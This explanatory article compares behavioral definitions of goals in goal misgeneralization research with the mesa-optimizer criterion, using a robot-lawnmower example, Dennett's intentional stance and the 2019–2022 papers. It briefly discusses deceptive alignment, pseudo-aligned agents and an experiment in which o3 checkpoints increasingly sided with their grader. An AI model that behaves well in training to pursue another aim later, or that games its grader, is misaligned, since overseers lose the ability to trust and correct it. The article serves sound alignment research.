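# Behavioral definitions of goals in goal misgeneralization research, compared with the mesa-optimizer criterion

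## What a trained policy is, and two ways of saying it has a goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system that did well in training keeps acting skillfully in a different kind of situation, but toward an outcome its designers never wanted. AI safety researchers have studied it under that name since 2022, often in programs that play simple video games.

Saying that a program heads for something credits it with a goal, and researchers have two ways to justify that claim. They can look at the program's behavior and say it has a goal if treating it as having one predicts what it does. Or they can look at how the program works and say it has a goal only if they find the right kind of mechanism inside. A program can pass the behavioral test and fail the mechanical one, so two careful people can watch the same video of a trained agent and disagree about whether it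 has a goal.

### Reward, and the policy it leaves behind

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a numerical score. At each step a program receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number, the *reward*. The part that does the picking is the *policy*: a mapping from observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so as to raise the expected total reward. If r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the usual quantity to maximize is the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

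Suppose a company trains a robot lawnmower in simulation. The network receives a camera image and a tilt sensor reading, and it sets the speed of the wheels. The reward is 1 when the mower reaches its charging dock and 0 at every other step. In every simulated garden, the dock is at the lowest point of the lawn. After a few million attempts, the mower reaches the dock from any starting point, steering around flowerbeds and garden chairs. The company then freezes the weights and ships the mower.

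The reward is not part of the trained policy. It was a line of code in the simulator, and the network in the finished mower turns images and tilt readings into wheel speeds without using a score. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that policies in conventional reinforcement learning generally no longer need rewards once they have stopped learning and their environment is static. Engineers who train a robot to fold clothes may fill the room with thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors just to compute the reward, and can remove them all afterwards. The exception, which is the subject of their note, is an agent that balances several rewards by a nonlinear rule, such as keeping the lower of two scores as high as possible. Its choices depend on which score is behind, so it needs the running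 totals after deployment too. The experiments on goal misgeneralization mostly involve a single reward.

So the reward explains how the weights got their values. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it does not follow that the policy seeks reward. During training, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but the same updates equally favor anything that reliably accompanies reward. Every update that favored reaching the dock in the simulated gardens also favored reaching the lowest point of the lawn, and the arithmetic does not single out either one as what the mower learned. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning to predict the environment. The best known of these is PPO, the algorithm behind the early game experiments.

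A policy can still end up tracking something close to its reward. Researchers at OpenAI tested intermediate versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers some feature of coding style and a rival authority prefers its opposite; in the other, the preferences are reversed. The gap between the copies' outputs measures how far the model sides with the grader, and it grew over the course of the run. Finding out what a given policy has come to pursue requires examining the policy itself, not just the reward function.

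### Two ways to fail in a new garden

The mower's gardens all came from one generator and shared one pattern. *Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. Researchers call the new situations *out of distribution*. The standard example is an image classifier that learned to recognize cows from photographs of Alpine pastures and fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

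Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on other data. For example, a mower that drives to docks and one that drives downhill get the same score in every training garden. Which weights training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's *inductive biases*, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others.

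Now suppose a customer installs the dock on a terrace at the top of a sloping lawn. If someone has also mounted the camera upside down, the mower circles, bumps into a chair and stops. This is a *capability failure*, in which the system no longer does anything competent out of distribution. If the camera is mounted correctly, the mower steers between the chairs and around the pond, reaches the low corner and sits there until its battery dies. This is *goal misgeneralization*, because the mower's skills carry over to the new garden but serve the wrong goal. Reaching the dock was the *intended objective*, while reaching the lowest point is the *behavioral objective*, the one the mower appears to optimize. The lowest point was a *proxy* for the dock in training, where the two went together, but in this garden they are in different places.

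The mower in the low corner scores zero on the reward it was trained with, so the reward function was not at fault. If the company had rewarded it for reaching low ground, it would be scoring well on a badly chosen measure, and the mistake would be in the reward specification.

A single real agent can show both failures. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which changed each episode, by following an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot past obstacles just as capably and collected repeated penalties. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had information about the falling score at every step. Such an input doesn't help a policy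 unless training has made the policy respond to it in the right way.

That agent would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still, which is better than accumulating penalties. This is the main reason to distinguish the two failures. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) argues that an incompetent system can at worst have an accident, while a competent system with the wrong objective does more harm the more competent it is.

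### Predicting a system by giving it a goal

A mower that ends up in a low corner once is weak evidence of a goal, since it might have rolled there. Describing it as having a goal starts to be useful when it reaches the low corner from many starting points and around obstacles it never met in training. Both groups whose experiments made goal misgeneralization a research topic drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why such behavior should count as having a goal.

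Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. To take the *physical stance* is to work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. To take the *design stance* is to skip the physics and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. People do this when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To take the *intentional stance* is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People constantly use the intentional stance on each other, and it also works on most mammals, on chess programs and, in a small way, on thermostats.

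Dennett then claimed that all there is to having beliefs and desires is being a system whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. This does not justify attributing them to everything, as it may seem to. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, but everyone already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing them is unjustified because it adds no predictions. Attributing a goal to the mower does add predictions. Someone who has watched it in ten gardens and decided that it is after the lowest point can say where it will stop in the eleventh without knowing anything about the weights.

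Another worry is that a goal then exists only for observers who find the strategy useful. Dennett answered that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. In his example, Martians can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern in the world if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

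Dennett's 1981 essay separates the claim that the strategy works from the claim that a matching pattern of inner states produces the behavior. Both are empirical, and one can accept the first while doubting the second. Dennett expected some version of the second claim to prove true of human beings, but denied that it was obvious. In his account, investigators first find that the strategy works, and only then try to interpret some of the system's inner states as representations, based on the part those states play in regulating its behavior.

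The contrast with the mechanical way of thinking is clearest with plants. Dennett holds that the strategy works even on apple trees. In his example, a grower in a place with late spring storms should plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses plants as its example of organisms that are not trying to achieve anything, but only carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. The two works disagree about which facts justify using the word "goal", even if they agree on all the facts about plants.

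The closest method in machine learning to Dennett's strategy is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Its central difficulty is that many reward functions fit any given behavior. Footage of the mower in its training gardens fits a reward for docks and a reward for low ground equally well, and we can only tell which fits better by observing the mower in a garden where the dock is not on low ground. The counterpart to the lectern is a function, noted by Hubinger and colleagues, that assigns 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to anything else. It fits every system, so it is useless as a description of any system's goal.

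### Three claims about one mower

"The mower's goal is the lowest point" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

- The *behavioral claim* is that what the mower does fits this goal in a stated range of situations, for instance on any smooth lawn, from any starting point.
- The *representational claim* is that something inside the network stands for the low point and steers the mower toward it.
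- The *search claim* is that the network compares candidate actions or plans by an internal objective, such as how low each would leave the mower. This is what Hubinger and colleagues require of a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned model that itself searches for options scoring high on an objective represented inside it.

The behavioral claim can be true when the representational one is false. For example, the network might have learned two reflexes. The mower turns until the tilt sensor reads "downhill" and then rolls forward, and if something blocks the way, it backs up and turns a little. On a smooth lawn this mower finds the lowest point every time, but it responds only to the slope under its wheels, and no part of it represents the place where it will end up.

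A different network might compute the direction of the low corner from the camera image and store it in a handful of units that control the wheels. If an experimenter overwrote those units, the mower would drive somewhere else. The representational claim is true of this network, but the search claim is still false, because the network follows the stored direction without comparing alternatives. For the search claim to be true, the network would have to do something like predict where each of several routes leads and take the one that ends lowest.

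On a smooth lawn, all three mowers finish in the same corner. If there is a hollow halfway down the slope, they may finish in different places. The reflex mower rolls in and stays, while a mower that compares whole routes can drive through if its predictions reach far enough. A behavioral claim therefore has to state the range of situations it covers. More behavioral testing can give evidence against a particular mechanism, but it seldom settles which one is at work, because someone could always add a third reflex for getting out of hollows.

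An inner target also doesn't guarantee the behavior. A mower can have the correct bearing to its target and never arrive because its wheels slip. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, count this among the basic problems of purely behavioral tests, since consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. They find no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, so they gather both behavioral and representational evidence. They had a language model steer through small grids toward a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal,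 and the agent's moves broadly agreed with it. This gives some support to a representational claim, but the support would be stronger if altering the map altered the moves, because a network can carry information that it does not use.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, review behavioral and mechanistic approaches and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. One problem they raise is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese in its maze may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, the lowest point of the lawn may also be the lowest point the mower can see, or the dampest. More tests will rule out some descriptions and leave others. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett's account can accept this, because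 he took how well a description fits to be the objective part, and his 1981 essay already allowed that two rival attributions might fit equally well, with no further fact to choose between them. But the argument does weaken any claim to have found *the* goal of a system from a handful of test situations.

### How the terms arrived

People have discussed these worries informally online since at least 2016. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues analyzed them systematically. They focused on learned optimizers and described, as a theoretical possibility, a system whose capabilities generalize while its objective does not. In 2020, Hubinger introduced the term *objective robustness* for the problem of keeping the right objective under distribution shift.

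The 2021 preprint by Koch and colleagues used that name and reported what they believed to be the first explicit experimental demonstrations, in small video games. They adopted Dennett's notion of a goal and did not assume that an agent represents its objective explicitly. An expanded version, with a formal definition, appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rohin Shah at DeepMind suggested the new name, and Koch and colleagues accepted it to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. They also stated that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, which their experiments did not demonstrate.

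The DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues, also from 2022, applied the term "goal misgeneralization" beyond reinforcement learning, including to language models. Its definition also drops the structural requirements of the 2019 mesa-optimizer criterion, and does not require a system to have an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

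## The 2019 criterion: internal search for an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". By their criterion, a trained network has a goal if it is an optimizer, and its goal is the objective it optimizes for.

The *search space* is a set of alternatives, such as outputs, plans or strategies. For the lawnmower, it could be the possible routes across the lawn. *Searching* means looking through the set for members that score well, so the mower takes a route because of how it compares with the others. The *objective function* supplies the scores, and it has to be inside the system. It isn't enough that an engineer could write down a function that the chosen routes happen to maximize.

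Planning programs clearly qualify as optimizers, and so does the training process, which searches for network weights that do well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*, using a Greek prefix they chose as the opposite of "meta". The term applies to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

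### Why behavior cannot settle it

Under this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, an example they credit to the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it was optimized to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose. An image classifier's purpose is to make few errors, but it generally does no optimizing of its own.

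A lookup table is a harder case than the cap, which nobody expects to plan. Suppose someone runs a maze-solving planner from every position in a maze and records each move in a table. The table solves the maze with the same moves as the planner but without comparing any routes, so nobody could tell the two apart from their moves in that maze. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a model of this kind, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

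Their example of a network that does meet the definition is TreeQN, which Gregory Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017). TreeQN is a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward each available action would lead to and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary Q-learning network computes these estimates directly from the observation. TreeQN first condenses the observation into an internal state, then builds a small tree of possible futures by predicting the state and reward that would follow from each action, and from each action after that. It estimates the first actions using the values further down the tree. Farquhar and colleagues found that TreeQN outperformed comparable networks without the tree in a box-pushing task and several Atari games.

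Engineers built tree search into TreeQN, so TreeQN shows only that a neural network can be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary Q-learning network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm on its own, but they had no example of this happening.

In 2021, Hubinger explained on AXRP, Filan's podcast, why the criterion refers to internal structure even though behavior is much easier to observe. He wanted to be able to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Filan objected that behavior should be easier to predict, because training selects mostly on behavior and researchers knew very little about what goes on inside networks. Hubinger agreed that training is mostly about behavior, but argued that when two networks behave identically in training, its inductive biases determine which one it produces. Those biases favor some internal structures over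 others, for instance simple ones over complicated ones. To judge whether they favor optimizers, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

The 2019 paper has a small model of this sort of reasoning. Suppose an environment comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total budget P of "optimization power", measured in bits, where one bit is enough to cut a set of candidates in half. It can spend the budget on tuning heuristics for the variants, or it can spend part of it, f(x), on finding a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. The power that goes into each variant is then

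(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all the variants, while the network's own search applies in full to whichever variant it is facing. If P is 1,000 bits and finding a network that does 20 bits of search takes 400 of them, then with 10 variants, heuristics alone provide 100 bits per variant and the searching network gets 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 variants, the figures are 10 and 6 + 20 = 26. So diverse environments should favor mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It also leaves f(x) unspecified, so it can't be used to work out how diverse a real training environment would have to be. Asking whether diversity favors mesa-optimizers makes sense only if "optimizer" refers to a kind of algorithm, which is why the term was defined structurally.

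### Base, mesa and behavioral objectives

The *base objective* is the criterion that the training process uses to choose between networks. In reinforcement learning it is usually the expected total reward. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses to choose between its own possible outputs. It is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good results in the training environment, rather than one a programmer wrote down. A network that does no searching has no mesa-objective.

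If we assume that a mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy by its own lights, the relation between the two is

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy. On the left, training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. On the right, the network with weights θ selects the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects training only through the policy it produces, so training can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior.

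Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward is for the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses and a network that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay during training shows that the reward is for the lamp, but this makes no difference because training selects networks by their behavior, and these two behave the same way.

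Hubinger and colleagues define the *behavioral objective* as the one a system appears to optimize, which they equate with the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behavior. They admit that by this standard bricks and bottle caps arguably have behavioral objectives. But a bottle cap's objective might be the trivial function that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does. We can't predict anything from that function, so to find out whether the cap will stay on in a hot car, we have to learn about plastic.

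Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective to be more informative, because a search selects its actions for a common end. The trained network no longer depends on the base objective, but its search still uses the mesa-objective, even in new situations. They therefore expect its behavior to follow the mesa-objective if the two objectives diverge after a distribution shift.

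That expectation depends on an assumption they acknowledge in a footnote. They are ultimately worried about a system that pushes the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They think this is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. If it is not necessary, a network made of heuristics could pursue an unsafe objective just as consistently, and a check for mesa-optimizers would miss it. If it is not sufficient, a network that uses search might still act inconsistently in new situations.

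### The red-door maze

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates a mismatch with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two always agree in the training mazes, so an agent that performs well on one also performs well on the other.

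If the agent reliably goes to the blue doors in new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, Hubinger and colleagues call it *robustly aligned*. If it reliably goes to the red objects instead, they call it *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective matched the base objective only on the training data. If it fails to navigate the mazes, that is a capability failure.

The maze was a thought experiment, and its description doesn't specify how the agent finds its way. One agent might imagine several paths, score each by whether it ends at something red, and take the best. Another might turn toward any red patch in view and follow the wall when something blocks its way. Both could end up at the red objects, but only the agent that compares paths would be pseudo-aligned as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, because their definition applies to mesa-optimizers. So if someone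 ran this experiment and the agent went for the red objects, the result would support a claim only about the agent's behavioral objective.

### Does the mesa-objective predict better?

The paper also appeared as a series of forum posts. In a comment on the introduction, Tom Everitt, who studies how incentives arise from an agent's objective, doubted that the distinction between mesa-objective and behavioral objective was real or important. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, replied, and his side of the discussion is on LessWrong in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*.

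Drawing on Dennett, Everitt noted that a tree behaves as if it were trying to soak up sunlight, and that this description predicts what the tree does whether or not it contains any search process. A trained Q-learning agent likewise behaves as if it were trying to raise its game score. Everitt expected the reply that the mesa-objective will predict behavior better outside the training distribution, and argued that it may well not. The Q-learning agent will keep pursuing a high score in new situations as long as its estimates stay accurate there, so its behavioral objective can still predict what it does. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and picks the plan with the highest predicted return meets the 2019 definition, but its model may be accurate only in the kind of situation it learned from. Elsewhere it will choose plans that don't lead where it predicts, so knowing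 its objective will not tell us where it ends up.

Mikulik was not sure that his answer was right. He said that treating any system as an agent with an objective is a leaky abstraction, a simplified description that fails in places, and that the aim is to know where it will fail. If we know only that a system looks as if it optimizes for something, we can't tell when that description will stop working, because we don't know what makes it work. But if we know that the system evaluates its options by a certain objective, we can expect failures where that evaluation no longer connects properly to the rest of the system. Everitt's planning agent, which has an unreliable model, is an example of the kind of failure we would expect on the structural view.

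Suppose a mower compares routes using a terrain model it learned on grass, and then it snows. Someone who knows how the mower works will suspect that the terrain model is now wrong. Someone who has only watched it find low ground in ten gardens has no particular reason to think that snow matters more than the color of the garden chairs. Mikulik's reply seems right about this, but it helps only people who know how the mower works. Everitt's point also stands, because a mesa-objective predicts behavior only in combination with the system's beliefs and abilities. The 2019 paper gives a similar example, a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so anyone who knew its objective but not its mistake would predict its behavior incorrectly.

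In a later discussion, Mikulik said he would happily drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that their goals, however they are best described, will in general differ from the reward. Rohin Shah replied that the 2019 paper leads people to worry about networks that contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He would have preferred them to worry about any network that generalizes badly in a way that can sensibly be called goal-directed, with the goal determined by the intentional stance. Mikulik said they basically agreed.

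Matthew Barnett warned in the same discussion that researchers who accept the structural definition might try to make a network safe by using interpretability tools to locate its objective. If the network isn't an optimizer, it may have no explicit objective to locate.

### Narrowing "inner alignment"

The 2019 paper introduced *inner alignment* as the problem of making a mesa-objective match the base objective. Others then began to use the phrase for any case in which a system's capabilities generalize and its objective does not. Hubinger tried to end the confusion in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) by reserving "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. He called the broader problem *objective robustness*, which concerns the behavioral objective and applies to a system of any structure. A mower that runs on reflexes and heads for low ground instead of its dock fails at objective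 robustness, but inner alignment doesn't apply to it because it isn't a mesa-optimizer.

In Hubinger's account, an inner-aligned mesa-optimizer is objective robust, but a system can be objective robust without being a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger counts even *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later, as an inner alignment problem only on the assumption that deception requires mesa-optimization. Without that assumption, Hubinger classes it under objective robustness.

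The implication holds only if a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective matches its mesa-objective, which Everitt had questioned. Hubinger partly answers this objection by treating poor pursuit of an objective as a separate failure, of *capability robustness*. He intends the behavioral objective to describe what the system would do if it never made mistakes. The mower in the snow would then have the right behavioral objective and pursue it badly. However, to apply this definition, an observer has to know which of the mower's movements are mistakes, which is hard without already knowing its objective.

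"Perfect" inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to solve this problem, but nobody had defined it. A commenter on the 2019 series asked whether it assumes that the agent acts optimally or allows for biases, and how it would choose between reward functions that fit the training data equally well. Mikulik agreed that the paper should not have introduced the idea with the words "more formally".

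### What a researcher would have to find

To show that a trained network is a mesa-optimizer, a researcher would need to find internal activity that represents several candidate actions or plans, a score for each, and a process by which the scores determine what the network does. Finding a stored target would support only the claim that the network represents an objective. The best evidence would come from interventions. If the researcher raised the score of a rejected plan and changed nothing else, the network should carry out that plan instead.

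This is a demanding requirement. Even TreeQN's designers, who knew it contained a planning tree, left it to future work to get interpretable plans from the tree's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues did no experiments because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The closest existing work they knew of was on networks that adapt to new tasks without changing their weights. The researchers who trained one such network argued that it must be running a learning procedure of its own, because it coped with such varied tasks. They were inferring internal structure from performance, which the lookup table example shows is risky.

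In 2021 Hubinger still said on the AXRP podcast that he had no idea how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, because researchers could not look inside them and check for search. He guessed that most were not. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, clearly had the behavioral objective of winning, but he suspected that it was mostly a collection of heuristics. Researchers have since found evidence of planning inside some game-playing networks.

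Better tools would not remove every difficulty, because the definition itself is vague in two places. One is the phrase "explicitly represented", which the 2019 paper's glossary replaces with "internally-represented". Filan tested the idea on Hubinger with an imaginary maze program. It has a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of a path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which a careless programmer has set up to find the minimum, so the program takes the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of what the variable holds, since that is what the program maximizes. This seems correct, but it means that nobody can identify an objective from a single component, because whether the system seeks or avoids a stored quantity depends on what the other components do with it. A neural network has no variable names, and the definition has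 no rule for when a preference spread over thousands of weights counts as explicit.

The term "search" is also vague. A Q-learning agent estimates a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. That could count as searching a very short list, with the values as the objective, and Mikulik was unsure whether to call such an agent an optimizer. He was less inclined to apply the term to agents trained with PPO, whose action probabilities are not meant to predict reward. Abram Demski asked whether a network would be searching if it had learned an algorithm as intricate as the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. He also asked how sophisticated a system could get without search. Hubinger answered that "mesa-optimizer" refers to something that mechanistically implements search. A bag of heuristics probably would not qualify, unless the heuristics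 guided a planning process.

Others have doubted that a sharp line separates systems that search from those that don't. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum post that explains another writer's distinction, contrasts systems that work out the best option afresh each time with systems that have learned to produce good answers directly. It treats these as two ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere in between. *The ground of optimization* drops the search requirement and defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. A reflex-driven mower that keeps returning to the low corner of a smooth lawn would, together with the lawn, fit this definition, even though the mower never compares routes.

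## The 2021 objective robustness work: why its authors defined goals by behavior

Two of the 2021 experiments began as plans for finding a mesa-optimizer. In September 2019, three months after *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared, Hubinger proposed training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then putting it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, find the exit, or navigate skillfully to the arrow. In the last case, its capabilities would have generalized but its objective would not.

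Hubinger argued that this last outcome required a network that does some sort of internal search, because only such a model has an objective that can fail to generalize. He was hopeful that standard networks could learn to search, but not confident. In his earlier list of proposals, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, he suggested that researchers might have to build an optimization procedure into the network as one of its layers.

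A few days later Matthew Barnett proposed a simpler game for showing "mesa misalignment". An agent walks through a maze of keys and chests. Any key opens any chest and is then used up, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there are many chests and few keys, so an agent can do well by grabbing every key it finds, because it will run into chests on the way. Barnett wanted to reverse the proportions and see whether the agent kept hoarding keys. He planned to compare the agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If the agent behaved more like the key collector, it had probably learned the wrong objective.

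This comparison would not have shown whether the agent searches. A program that plans a route through all the keys and a network that reacts only to the nearest key can make nearly the same moves. One reader doubted that key collecting would count as evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was too simple, but still wanted the experiment, to give people a real agent to debate. Another asked why search mattered, since the danger comes from capabilities that generalize when the objective doesn't. Shah made the same point about Hubinger's plan. He wrote that a network can learn heuristics that don't look like search and still generalize capably, and that anyone who wants to know its goal can take the intentional stance and infer a behavioral objective.

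Koch, Langosco and their collaborators, who met through AI Safety Camp, did what Shah described. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), they credit Hubinger with the idea for their first maze and Barnett with the idea for the keys and chests. They swapped the roles of object and location in Hubinger's maze. He had wanted the agent to learn to go to the exit and feared that it would learn to go to the arrow. They wanted it to learn to go to an object, a piece of cheese, and the risk was that it would learn to go to the place where the cheese always lay in training. Either the object or the location can be the intended objective, because the training mazes don't distinguish between them. One reader of Hubinger's proposal looked at the larger maze and could not tell whether the agent was meant to go to the arrow or the exit.

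### A label that does not mention search

The group announced its results in a forum post on 23 June 2021, and Koch and Langosco published a companion post on terminology the same day. The announcement equated the behavioral objective with a goal in Dennett's sense. The group kept this definition informal because people already reason about other systems' intentions in this way, and because working out a formal behavioral definition was more than the project could take on. They hoped somebody would write one later, partly because a precise definition might give researchers something to check for inside a network.

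Defining goals by behavior was practical because the researchers could identify an objective robustness failure from what an agent did. For example, an agent trained to fetch a coin counted as a failure when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers also looked inside that agent's network to see what it reacted to, but whether the agent had a goal did not depend on what they found.

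The definition also covers systems that don't search. Koch and Langosco thought that powerful AI systems might run on a complicated mix of heuristics that had worked well in training. If such a system acted competently but toward the wrong outcome, it would have no mesa-objective that could explain the failure. The behavioral definition still applies as long as an observer can make sense of what the system does by attributing a goal to it. Koch and Langosco admitted that this condition might fail. If the mix of heuristics is messy enough, attributing objectives of any kind to the system will not help anyone predict what it does.

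The group was also writing for machine learning researchers, who had studied robustness under distribution shift for years, mostly by measuring how far performance drops. In an abstract for the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lauro Langosco and Lee Sharkey presented the group's finding as another kind of robustness failure, with different risks. The group demonstrated it in Procgen, a set of video games that other researchers had designed to test whether an agent's skills generalize. In announcing the work, the group hoped it would have an effect like that of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. That example had persuaded many people that badly specified rewards were a real problem.

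Finally, the group used the label to avoid claiming too much. Many readers associated "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimizers, and Koch and Langosco wanted no confusion over "whether this is the first empirical demonstration of mesa-optimization (it is not)". They noted that they had demonstrated inner misalignment only in the broad sense of "inner alignment" that Hubinger had tried to retire. The 2022 paper also states that "our work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

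Langosco and colleagues also explain why neither problem is a special case of the other. A network can pursue the wrong goal without internal search, and a mesa-optimizer with the right objective can still pursue it in unwanted ways. For example, a system meant to predict accurately might make its own predictions come true. Langosco and colleagues concede that goal misgeneralization might be equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough, but say they preferred a term that does not depend on any notion of optimization.

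Dropping the claim about search left the 2021 work more open to a problem Hubinger had warned about in 2019, that a demonstration could be too trivial. If researchers deliberately make two reward functions agree on all the training data, they should not be surprised when the agent follows the one they didn't have in mind. Hubinger thought this observation was a good part of the problem, but he wanted to see it in environments that nobody had rigged. The coin game and the mazes are close to what he warned about, since in training the coin was always at the end of the level and the cheese always in the corner. A finding about the network's algorithm would have been interesting even in a rigged maze, but a finding about behavior alone depends more on whether the same thing happens where nobody arranged the coincidence. The keys and chests are a somewhat better case, because collecting keys and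 opening chests were different things even in training.

### Objective-focused and generalization-focused approaches

The companion post presents the choice of definition as part of a larger disagreement about how to divide the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

Koch and Langosco trace the *objective-focused approach* to the 2019 paper and Hubinger's later post. In this approach, developers must first find an objective that would lead to good behavior in every situation the system could meet, then make sure that the system's own objective matches it. In the *generalization-focused approach*, they must first get the behavior they want on the training distribution, then make sure that the system behaves acceptably everywhere else.

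The lawnmower company could take either approach. Under the objective-focused approach, its engineers would ask whether "1 for reaching the dock" is the right reward for gardens with terraces, ponds and sleeping cats, and then whether the mower has adopted it as its objective. Under the generalization-focused approach, they would ask what the mower will do when it reaches a terrace. They would not ask whether the reward is right for terraces, because if no training garden has one, the score that the reward function would give there never changes the mower's weights.

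Koch and Langosco credit the generalization-focused approach to a talk and various comments by Shah. When Shah summarized their post for his newsletter, he strongly preferred this approach, but noted that his opinion was not independent evidence because they had partly taken the description from him. He had already disagreed with the neat divisions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, commenting there that he expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear line between becoming more capable and getting the objective right.

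In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits any account of an AI catastrophe into a story about how people build the system and a story about how it then does harm, and he asks that both be about the same kind of system. Anyone whose harm story starts with an explicit internal search has to show that training produces one, while a story about bad generalization can start from any trained network.

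The generalization-focused approach can divide up the problem without using the concept of a goal. A system that hides an unwanted goal until after training and a system whose heuristics fail in a new setting both generalize badly, and developers have to prevent both. Koch and Langosco still thought a system's goals, if it has any, are worth knowing because they help predict how it will generalize. They also thought the objective-focused approach would be useful if networks learn to plan by internal objectives and researchers can work out how.

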